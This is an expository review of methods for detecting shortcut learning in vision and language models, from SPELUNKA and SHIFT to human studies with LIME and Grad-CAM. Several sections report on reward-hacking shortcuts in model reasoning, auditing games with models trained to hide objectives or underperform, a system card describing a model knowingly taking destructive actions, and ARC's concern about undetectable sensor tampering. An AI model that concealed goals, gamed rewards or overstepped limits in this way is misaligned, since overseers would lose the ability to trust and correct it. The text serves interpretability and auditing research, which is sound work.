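Software can also propose the descriptions. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, do this for vision-language models, which score how well an image matches a piece of text. Their method needs no labels and no mistakes to study:

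1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection.
2. A language model extracts objects, descriptions and settings from the captions, and a clustering program merges terms such as "TV" and "television".
3. The model under examination ranks the images by how well they match a query, such as "person".
4. The program calculates how much more often each feature appears among the top-ranked images than in the whole collection:

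$$\Delta(e) = p_{\text{top}}(e) - p_{\text{all}}(e)$$

If grass appears in 50% of all cow photographs but in 90% of those that a model ranks highest for "cow", $\Delta$ is 40 percentage points. The program reports a feature only if the difference is statistically significant and, usually, at least five points.

Captioning models make mistakes, but Parent and colleagues prove that these needn't change the direction of the result. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the captioner mentions a feature when it is present, and $\beta$ the probability that it does so when the feature is absent. Then, on average,

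$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha - \beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

If the captioner mentions grass in 80% of photographs with grass and 10% of those without, a 40-point difference in how often grass appears in top-ranked images and in the rest shrinks to 28 points in the captions. The proof assumes that the captioner is equally accurate on both groups, which may not be true if it has learned the same associations as the model under examination. If the captioner never mentions a feature, as could easily happen with a slight blur, the captions can't reveal it.

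In one test, Parent and colleagues searched FairFace, a collection of photographs of faces, for "person". With the model AIMv2, Asian women were over-represented among the top results by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 and smiling people by 12.3. With one version of CLIP, another vision-language model, smiling people were under-represented by 8.7 points. The method can therefore show differences between candidate models that nobody had thought to look for.

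They repeated the search on a second collection of faces. Of the 15 differences they could compare, 14 had the same direction as before. The exception was smiling in that version of CLIP. This suggests that most of the associations come from the models rather than from one particular set of photographs.

Parent and colleagues also tested how well the features predict which images a model ranks in its top 5%. With 16 features, the average AUC was 0.93. For faces, it was 0.97, compared with 0.72 for the best adapted version of an earlier method. With fewer features, the advantage was less consistent. For jewellery, two features gave an AUC of 0.56, while adapted versions of two other methods, Domino and Distill, scored 0.61 and 0.63.

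These figures measure how closely a feature is associated with the ranking, not whether the feature is spurious or whether the model uses it. Smiling faces, for example, might rank highly because they tend to face the camera. And a feature that defines the object, such as a ring in a search for jewellery, can predict the ranking without being spurious. Parent and colleagues accept that their method doesn't determine whether an association is harmful or relevant, and that it can't replace human judgement.

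Their test on Waterbirds is less convincing. The program extracted terms such as "water", "ocean" and "forest" from the captions. They present this as recovering the known background shortcut, but it shows only that the captions mention the backgrounds. A feature can be present, and even predict the label, without affecting the model. For example, Bell and colleagues note that a model that receives only greyscale images can't exploit a correlation with colour.

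### Shortcuts in written reasoning

Lapuschkin and colleagues also studied a network that played computer pinball better than people do. Its maps did not highlight the flippers. The researchers watched it play and found that it nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a high-scoring switch. The game allowed this, but a real machine would have stopped the round. Language models can learn similar tricks when a program rewards their answers, and their written reasoning may not show it.

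In *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (September 2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues count a response as shortcut reasoning if its answer passes with a hint or loophole in place but fails without it. The table shows their three settings for mathematics problems.

| Setting | Source of the shortcut | Response counts as a shortcut if |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | The prompt says that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain number, which is correct | The model answers wrongly without the hint |
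| Implicit hint | The index number of each question is its answer, and the model learns this in training | The model answers wrongly without the hint |
| Reward bias | During training, the checking program also accepts any number divisible by 5 | The answer fails under an unbiased checker |

In one example of reward bias, the correct answer was the sum of 1 and 15, which is 16. The model worked out both numbers correctly but answered 15. Similar tests used problems about computer code.

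Their detection method, ConfLens, relies on the idea that a model using a shortcut settles on its answer too early. It cuts off the written reasoning after each step and adds markers that force the model to answer. It then examines the probabilities $p_i$ that the model gives to each possible next token, a word or part of a word:

$$C = \sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This confidence score is zero when the model is certain and negative otherwise. Two equally likely tokens give −0.69, while probabilities of 99% and 1% give −0.06. ConfLens plots the score over the course of the reasoning and measures the area under the curve. If confidence is high from the start, the area is large, and the method flags the response.

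Zhang and colleagues compared it with TRACE, an earlier method that samples several answers from each unfinished piece of reasoning. The table gives the AUC for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of three small language models they tested.

| Setting | Mathematics, TRACE | Mathematics, ConfLens | Code, TRACE | Code, ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hint | 0.702 | 0.784 | 0.601 | 0.637 |
| Implicit hint | 0.923 | 0.874 | 0.708 | 0.774 |
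| Reward bias | 0.941 | 0.928 | 0.759 | 0.773 |

ConfLens was better on code and more than ten times as fast, but TRACE was better at detecting implicit hints in mathematics for all three models. Both methods did worse on code than on mathematics, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to code's longer answers. ConfLens uses only the first token of an answer, which may reveal little when the answer is long. Asking the models how confident they were was unreliable, because they often reported less confidence when using a shortcut.

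They also asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to read the reasoning and judge whether it was genuine. It did worse than ConfLens in every setting. But the prompt they print contains only the response, not the question, so GPT-4o couldn't see any hint. We therefore can't infer much from this comparison about how well a newer model, or a person, would do with the full exchange.

Zhang and colleagues' removal test is clear, but it misses cases where a model uses the hint even though it could solve the problem without it. A model may also be highly confident at the start because it knows the answer to an easy question, not because it is using a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues used only difficult mathematics problems, which would make such false alarms rarer than in ordinary use. ConfLens was also less accurate early in training, when models had only begun to exploit the hints.

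ConfLens can flag a response even when nobody knows the shortcut, but it doesn't identify the shortcut. Someone still has to find the hint and remove it to confirm the suspicion. The researchers also set the flagging threshold using examples they had labelled by removing a known hint or loophole, so the threshold may not suit an unfamiliar one.

### When the shortcut is always there

Most of these searches depend on data in which the shortcut is sometimes absent. If every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, a model that uses the background makes no mistakes, so slice discovery has none to group. SPELUNKA would find grass in 100% of the top-ranked cow photographs and in 100% of the rest, a difference of zero. The removal test for language models creates the missing cases, but someone must identify the hint first.

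Attribution maps can still highlight the grass in such a collection, and SpRAy might put all the cow maps in one group. A person must then recognise that the highlighted region is not part of a cow to discover the shortcut. That is easy for grass or blue padding but much harder for a blurred background.

If the person can't recognise the shortcut, the practical remedy is to collect unlabelled images from elsewhere, as with DivDis, and look first at those on which the candidate models disagree.

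## Inspecting internal features and circuits

A network may have one internal feature that responds to animal shapes and another that responds to green texture. A researcher can switch off either one and see whether the network's answer changes, even if every cow in the dataset stands on grass. Internal features could also, in principle, represent properties that have no particular location in the image, such as blur, which attribution maps had trouble showing.

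### How a person reads an internal feature

The obvious units to inspect are single neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of features that are easier to interpret. For an activation vector $x$,

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each feature is a direction $v_i$, and $f_i(x)$ measures how active it is on the input $x$. The constant $b$ is the same for all inputs, and $\epsilon(x)$ is what the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training rewards a small $\epsilon(x)$ but penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time.

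In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had entries. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than neurons.

To find out what a feature means, a person usually looks at the passages of text that activate it most. If these are all sentences about women, with the highest activations on "she" and "her", the feature probably has to do with gender. To see how the feature affects the output, the person can switch it off and check which words become more or less likely.

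The person then writes a short label. A language model can also write the label, and a second model can test it by using it to predict whether the feature will be active on new text. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran this test on a widely used autoencoder, which scored 0.84. A good score means that the label describes when the feature is active, but it may not describe the feature's effect.

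### SHIFT

Marks and colleagues used these features to repair a biased classifier, with a method they call SHIFT. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70M's activations and then followed four steps:

1. Find the features behind the classifier's answers. For each feature, estimate how much the loss $m$ would change if the feature were zero:

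$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 3 and a gradient of −0.4. Switching it off would raise the loss by about 1.2, so the classifier relies on it. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version based on integrated gradients. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects, which together form a circuit.

2. Inspect each feature and decide whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

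3. Switch off the irrelevant features.

4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same data, to restore accuracy that the edit has cost.

They tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% means its answers were unrelated to gender.

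| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With further training, SHIFT almost matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though the further training used only male professors and female nurses. When the researchers instead used the balanced data's gender labels to choose which 55 features to switch off (fourth row), the classifier did as well on profession as when they used their own judgement, but worse on the worst group. They couldn't apply SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

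Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method for people who don't know the shortcut in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this, because they planted the link with gender and made the 67 judgements themselves. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, only participants who knew about possible shortcuts rejected the spurious network. Someone who had never thought of gender might still have noticed so many features about women and men, but the SHIFT experiment doesn't show this.

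SHIFT needs no labels beyond those in the training set, but it does need other text to show what each feature means. That text came from The Pile, a large general collection in which some nurses are men. SHIFT is similar in this respect to DivDis, which relies on unlabelled data that breaks the correlation found in the training set.

### Many edited versions of one model

SHIFT is a form of model selection, even though it starts with one model. Each of the 67 features can be on or off, which gives $2^{67}$ possible classifiers, or about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$. The person picks one of them by judging each feature. Held-out accuracy would not help with this choice, as in the cows and camels example.

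Editing avoids the problem of a pool in which every candidate has learned the same shortcut, but the model must already contain the features that the intended rule needs. Pythia-70M did, because it had learned about professions from general text before anyone trained the classifier. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on digits and photographs used only the digit, so switching off their digit features would probably leave little to classify with.

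### Automated SHIFT and its problems

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) turned SHIFT into a benchmark for autoencoders. A language model can take the person's place, or a program can switch off the features most closely tied to a classifier trained to predict gender directly. The second option requires gender labels, so it measures how well an autoencoder separates gender from profession and leaves out the discovery of the shortcut. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for autoencoders, includes it as "spurious correlation removal", with the score

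$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy after the edit, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended concept. A score of 1 means the edit recovers all the lost accuracy. Without further training, the original SHIFT experiment scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

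Automated scores can be much lower. Chanin tested an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b, a larger language model, and found an average score of 0.17 with ten features switched off and 0.35 with 500. The difference from 0.86 could come from the model, the autoencoder or the automatic choice of features.

It could also come from the score itself. Chanin tracked four autoencoders and found that the 500-feature score fell during training, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. The ten-feature score fell for two of the four. Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial activations, where the true features are known, and found that the score was negatively correlated with quality when many features were switched off. He concludes that researchers shouldn't use the score to evaluate autoencoders. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) still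 reports it.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers found in chat conversations. The feature failed to generalise when the same model received ordinary web text. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training data. If that data links gender and profession, the autoencoder might merge them into one feature, and a person using SHIFT could not remove one without the other.

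### Predicting which models will generalise

SHIFT uses a model's internals to change the model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) instead uses internals to predict which of several hundred models had learned the intended rule. It is the most direct test of choosing candidate models by their internals.

The main task was to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing parentheses among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data:

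- The counting rule accepts a string if $o(n) = c(n)$.
- The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position, so that no parenthesis closes before it opens.

Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. The string `(())` satisfies both, while `())(` satisfies only the counting rule, because its third symbol closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The out-of-distribution test consisted of 1,000 strings that satisfy only the counting rule.

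Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They varied the number of layers from one to three, the number of attention heads per layer, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the starting weights and the order of the training data. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary validation strings, so accuracy on those strings could not distinguish them.

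On the test strings, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 61 of these had only one layer. Another 28 agreed with the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and many fell between these two groups. Eighteen one-layer models accepted a string if its first symbol was an opening parenthesis, though they didn't use this shortcut on ordinary strings.

### The attention patterns

An attention head gives each input position a weight that determines how much information the model takes from there. Li and colleagues examined the weights at the end of the string, where the model produces its answer. They looked for heads that separated violations (positions where $o(j) < c(j)$) from all other positions. They counted a head as hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the relevant strings, it gave every position of one kind more weight than every position of the other.

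The hierarchical heads were of two main types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to violations. Sign-matching heads did so only if the last symbol was a violation, and otherwise favoured the other positions. Of the models with hierarchical heads, 81% had only the sign-matching type, 9% had only the violation-detecting type and 8% had both.

The prediction was that a model with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings would follow the nesting rule on the test strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head did so more than half the time. About a third of the models that followed the nesting rule had no such head.

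A second experiment used 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb, which were always the same word in training. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". In this experiment, the telltale pattern was an attention head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of ordinary sentences.

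Li and colleagues then measured how well such evidence works on models that were not used to fit the predictor. The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance of picking the right one of two candidates, with ties broken at random.

| Evidence | Parentheses, random held-out models | Parentheses, new training settings | English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
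| Five attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 | – |

The training settings were the best guide when the predictor had already seen models with the same settings. They were almost useless for models with new settings, where the internal evidence still helped. The attention statistics, which included the largest weight and the share of attention on the end of the string, did about as well as the hierarchical heads. However, a program had to learn how to use these statistics from models whose behaviour on the test strings was already known, while a person could come up with the hierarchical pattern by thinking about the task.

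Choosing among the English models is the closest case to choosing among retrained copies, because they differed essentially only in their random seeds. Of the 79 models, 59 had the telltale head, and 76% of those followed the main-clause rule. These 59 included 85% of all the models that followed the rule, which implies a total of about 53. A model picked at random would therefore follow the rule about 67% of the time, and picking one with the head raises that chance by only nine percentage points. The head's absence is more informative, since only about 40% of the models without it followed the rule.

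### Prediction without causation

To test whether the hierarchical heads caused the behaviour they predicted, Li and colleagues forced every head to give equal weight to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less often, as expected, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The sign-matching pattern had therefore predicted use of the nesting rule even though it made models less likely to follow it. In the English models, removing the predictive heads made almost no difference.

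A sign-matching head is therefore useful for choosing a model, even though it doesn't faithfully explain why a model follows the nesting rule. A pattern that predicts behaviour is enough to choose between finished models, but editing a model requires knowing what causes its behaviour. Someone who used a method like SHIFT on these models and kept every component that seemed related to nesting would have kept the heads that interfered with it.

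The experiment also shows why edits are hard to check. Equalising the attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but often had a large effect on the test strings, and the two changes were only weakly correlated (0.24). In addition, a quarter of the heads identified as sign-matching on ordinary strings consistently favoured violations on the test strings.

Because Li and colleagues chose tasks with known rules, they knew what patterns to look for. Software then applied their criteria, so the study does not show whether a person would spot the right pattern unaided. They expect the method to be harder to use on larger models, where individual attention heads matter less.

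### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, people examine a language model trained to behave in some undesirable way, without knowing what the behavior is. In one such game in 2025, four teams examined a model that had been trained to conceal its objective of exploiting flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference. In another game that year, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

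People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 target models for it to investigate. Each target had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers instilled the behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the targets from revealing it.

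The investigator could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target and tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and did better with three tools that don't examine the target's internals. The best tool overall raised the success rate to 58.0%. It used another language model to write the beginnings of many different texts, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

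Tools that used model internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on targets trained with documents and the weaker protection against confessing, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on targets with the stronger protection. Overall, sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of target.

Autoencoder features helped the investigator in some cases. For one target that opposed AI regulation, it succeeded once in 16 runs with chat alone and eight times when it could also see the features, some of which concerned regulation and criticism of government. But with each of three other tools, it succeeded 14 or 15 times. Another target cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. One of its active features was labelled as the input and output format of competitive programming problems. The investigator saw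 this label but asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of checking for cheating.

A relevant feature can thus be visible without leading the auditor to a correct verdict. A person or a stronger language model might have drawn the right conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that their target models may be easier to audit than models that develop bad behaviour in ordinary training, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces inside a model.

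### System cards in 2026

Developers of large language models have begun to inspect their models' internals before release, and they describe their tests in documents called system cards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic says it "experimented with" sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability methods while checking the model for problems such as sabotage.

Anthropic's next major card covered Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), which the company called its most capable model to date. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial summary of the card, lists some of the features Anthropic's researchers examined, with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". As in SHIFT, they used gradients to find the features that affected the model's actions. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, features related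 to rule violation and concealment were regularly active when the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour testing period before the model became available in its internal agentic tools, and interpretability staff took part in the review.

The decision to restrict outside access to Mythos Preview was instead based on the model's cybersecurity capabilities, according to *Overview*, from the same summary. The evidence for these capabilities includes a perfect score on Cybench, a behavioural test made up of hacking challenges.

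In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internals indicates that the model represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Behavioural tests can count such actions but don't easily distinguish a model that misunderstands the rules from one that knowingly breaks them. This distinction could affect how developers try to fix the problem, even if it doesn't determine whether they release the model.

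### Incomplete explanations and misleading labels

One objection to relying on internal features is that they explain only part of a model. The autoencoders used by Marks and colleagues did not reproduce between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations. This remainder could include a shortcut that nobody inspecting the features would see. Circuits small enough to label by hand also leave a lot out. In one grammar task, a circuit with 86 components accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance.

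SHIFT deals with the first problem by leaving the unexplained remainder in place, so the classifier keeps working. In the biographies experiment, the remainder can have contained little of the shortcut, because the edited classifier's answers matched gender only 54% of the time. But Marks and colleagues knew this only because they had balanced test data, and someone without such data would have to trust the edit.

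Labels can also be misleading. Lee, Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor". If every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that makes the translation masculine could be labeled "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or "male", which would not. Both labels fit the training data equally well, so someone has to test the neuron on other inputs, such as a sentence that says the doctor is a man, to choose between them.

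Lee, Liu and colleagues think that researchers can answer this objection if they treat each explanation of a model as a scientific hypothesis. The explanation should be falsifiable by experiment, reproducible across runs and slightly different inputs, and able to predict how the model will behave on untested inputs. An interpretation that met all three standards would itself be a form of evaluation, because it could distinguish two models with the same benchmark score.

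They judge that current methods fall short. They rate sparse autoencoders "maybe" on falsifiability and prediction but say these fail on reproducibility. Concept bottleneck models, which predict human-defined concepts first and base their answers on those, are rated falsifiable but not predictive. Attention is rated as failing all three standards, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that attention patterns predicted behaviour on unseen data fairly well. The difference may be that Li and colleagues tested their patterns on hundreds of models, whereas people often look at a single attention map and trust their intuition.

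### The cost per model

Marks and colleagues interpreted 67 features by hand for a language model that was tiny by 2024 standards. A person comparing ten candidate models would have to repeat this work for each one. Each separately trained model also needs its own autoencoders, which take a lot of computing power to train.

Marks and colleagues reply that autoencoders need to be trained only once for each model and that more autoencoders for large open models are becoming public. This helps when the candidates are classifiers built on the same unmodified language model, since they can share the autoencoders and the labels. It helps less with candidates like the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained from scratch.

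### Mechanisms that nobody can tell apart

Even with better tools and more labour, people may not always be able to tell how a model produced an answer. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center asks whether a model could produce the same answer in two very different ways that no practical method can tell apart.

Its closest example is Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test $n$, pick a random number $a$ smaller than $n$ and check whether

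$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

Every prime passes. Almost all other numbers fail for most choices of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. A prime passes for a simpler reason, which is that its only prime factor is itself. The test gives the same result in both cases, and following its calculation step by step doesn't directly show which reason applies.

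Mathematicians have since found better tests that distinguish the two, but people knew Fermat's test long before then. ARC worries that training could likewise produce a model without producing a way to tell its mechanisms apart. ARC's main concern is an AI system that predicts good sensor readings both when a plan works and when someone tampers with the sensors. If no efficient method separates the two cases, understanding the model in other ways won't help.

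The essay's author knows of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms that all known methods of this kind fail to distinguish. But he gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected sensor tampering. A single strange counterexample would matter to ARC, which wants methods that work even in the worst case. It would matter less to someone choosing between biography classifiers, where the gender and profession features were separate enough for a person to sort by hand.

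## How well people tell sound models from shortcut models

In the SHIFT experiment, the researchers who planted the shortcut also judged the features. Someone choosing a model in practice may not know what the shortcut is and may know little about machine learning. The main experiments on how such people judge models date from 2016 to 2024, so they tested old and mostly small models. The earliest gave encouraging results, but most later ones did not.

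### Two text classifiers

The study closest to human-in-the-loop model selection comes from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues compared their newsgroup classifier, which relied on words such as "Posting", with a version trained on data from which they had manually removed many of the features that don't generalise. They tested both on 819 web pages about atheism and 819 about Christianity.

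| Classifier | Held-out posts | New web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Held-out accuracy favours the wrong classifier here by 5.4 percentage points, so a narrow Rashomon set would not even include the better one.

The participants were crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had a basic knowledge of religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw explanations of both classifiers side by side, along with the posts, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each person looked at six posts, with six words per explanation.

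Since six posts are a tiny sample, it matters which six a person sees. Ribeiro and colleagues tried random posts and a method called submodular pick, which looks for posts whose explanations cover as many important words as possible. If $W_{ij}$ is the size of word $j$'s weight in the explanation of post $i$, the importance of the word is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

and the method looks for the set of posts $V$ with the highest coverage:

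$$c(V) = \sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\,W_{ij} > 0 \text{ for some } i \in V\,\big]\, I_j$$

Suppose "Posting" has an importance of 3, "God" 2 and "Jesus" 1. A post explained by "Posting" and "God" covers a total importance of 5. A second post explained by the same two words adds nothing, but one explained by "Jesus" adds 1, so the method selects that one.

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared LIME with a simpler "greedy" explanation, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. They tested both types of explanation on posts chosen by submodular pick and on random posts, with 100 people for each of the four combinations. In every combination, most people picked the cleaned classifier. More people did so with LIME than with greedy explanations, and many more did so with submodular pick than with random posts.

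No group chose without explanations, so the natural baseline is random guessing. An earlier study that Ribeiro and colleagues cite suggests indirectly that the explanations helped, because its participants looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes without noticing its serious problems. But this shortcut was easy to recognise, since people don't need training to see that "Posting" has little to do with God. The researchers had also built the better classifier by deleting features that don't generalise, so participants only had to apply roughly the same standard to pick it.

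### A simulated judge

In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested model selection with a program in place of the person. They added ten artificial features to product reviews, which the models had to classify as positive or negative. In the training and validation data, each artificial feature appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of the reviews in each class, so it no longer predicted the class.

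They then trained pairs of random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, until they had a pair whose validation accuracies differed by no more than 0.1% and whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. The program marked as untrustworthy any artificial feature that appeared in the explanations of a few validation reviews. It then counted how many of each model's predictions depended on the marked features and picked the model with fewer such predictions.

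Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better model more often than greedy explanations did. Gradient-based explanations were only slightly better than random choice. The simulation shows that a good explanation can contain enough information to separate two models with nearly the same validation score. It is weak evidence about human judgement, because the program was designed to recognise every artificial feature, while a person would have to work out which features were artificial.

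### Deleting words instead of choosing

In another experiment in the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowdworkers correct the original newsgroup classifier. The workers saw explanations of the classifier and marked words it should not use. Retraining without the words marked by each of the first ten workers produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then corrected each of these, and five more corrected each of the results, which gave 250 classifiers after three rounds. Accuracy on the web pages improved considerably, although the workers didn't know those pages existed. A full series of three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work.

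This experiment also shows how much the workers agreed. With submodular pick, they removed an average of 200 words over the three rounds. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these words, but all of them chose only 68. A majority vote would therefore have deleted most of the words, while requiring unanimity would have kept about two-thirds of them.

Deleting words is easier than judging a model. Each round showed ten posts with ten words each, so a worker who removed 200 words in three rounds rejected at least two-thirds of the words shown. Deleting a harmless word probably does little damage when many others carry similar information. A worker can therefore improve a classifier without being able to say whether it is good enough to use or whether another candidate is better.

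### Huskies in the snow

In the best-known experiment in the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw the classifier's predictions for ten photographs. It was wrong about two of them, a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations of those predictions.

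| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations clearly helped the students identify the snow. The effect on trust is harder to interpret because the study had no sound classifier for comparison. Trust would also fall if explanations made people more suspicious of every model, which would not help them choose between models. The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without explanations.

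The students also had help from their courses, which had taught them about spurious correlations, and from the model's two mistakes, which suggested that it relied on snow. This is why almost half of them mentioned the snow before they saw any explanation. When candidate models make nearly the same predictions on the available data, as in the cows and camels example, people have no such mistakes to work from.

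### Two image networks

In their 2016 paper on Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues compared two networks, VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. VGG-16 scored 79.1 on a standard measure of accuracy for the photographs they used, and AlexNet scored 69.2. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that people couldn't simply choose the network with fewer mistakes.

In this study, 54 crowdworkers saw one map from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable. A score of 2 meant VGG-16 was clearly more reliable, 1 slightly more reliable, and 0 equally reliable. Negative scores favoured AlexNet. The average score was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM, so people on average favoured VGG-16, the more accurate network, even though both networks made the same predictions.

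It is not clear why the workers preferred it. Both methods later failed the sanity checks. The workers might have been responding to how tidy the maps looked, which could depend on a network's design as much as on what it had learned. If so, the maps would be little help in choosing among 50 copies of ResNet-50, which all have the same design.

Another result in the paper supports this explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs containing two kinds of object, made a map for one of them, and asked 43 workers which of the two it showed. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation, when guessing would give about 50%. So workers could recognise the better network from guided backpropagation maps even though they couldn't tell which object those maps showed.

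Neither network had a planted shortcut. The study also shows only that people can sometimes recognise the more accurate of two networks, which could have been identified from test accuracy.

### Dogs with matching backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in one of the networks they trained to recognise ten breeds of dog. In that network's training photographs, each breed always had its own background. Beagles appeared in front of a canyon, for example, and Chihuahuas in front of a blue sky.

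The 54 participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. They played the part of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. For each network they saw photographs of four breeds with the network's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend it for sale. Besides the normal network and the one with the backgrounds, they saw three other faulty cases:

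- a network whose last layer the researchers had reset to random values
- a network trained on random labels
- a normal network applied to breeds it had never seen

The participants firmly rejected these three, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They seldom gave the maps as their reason.

The network trained on photographs with matching backgrounds was tested on photographs with the same backgrounds, so its predictions probably helped participants little. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but they rejected this network less firmly than the others, and some recommended it. The median rating was 2 with input gradients and SmoothGrad, and 3 with integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can reveal a shortcut without leading people to a reliable decision.

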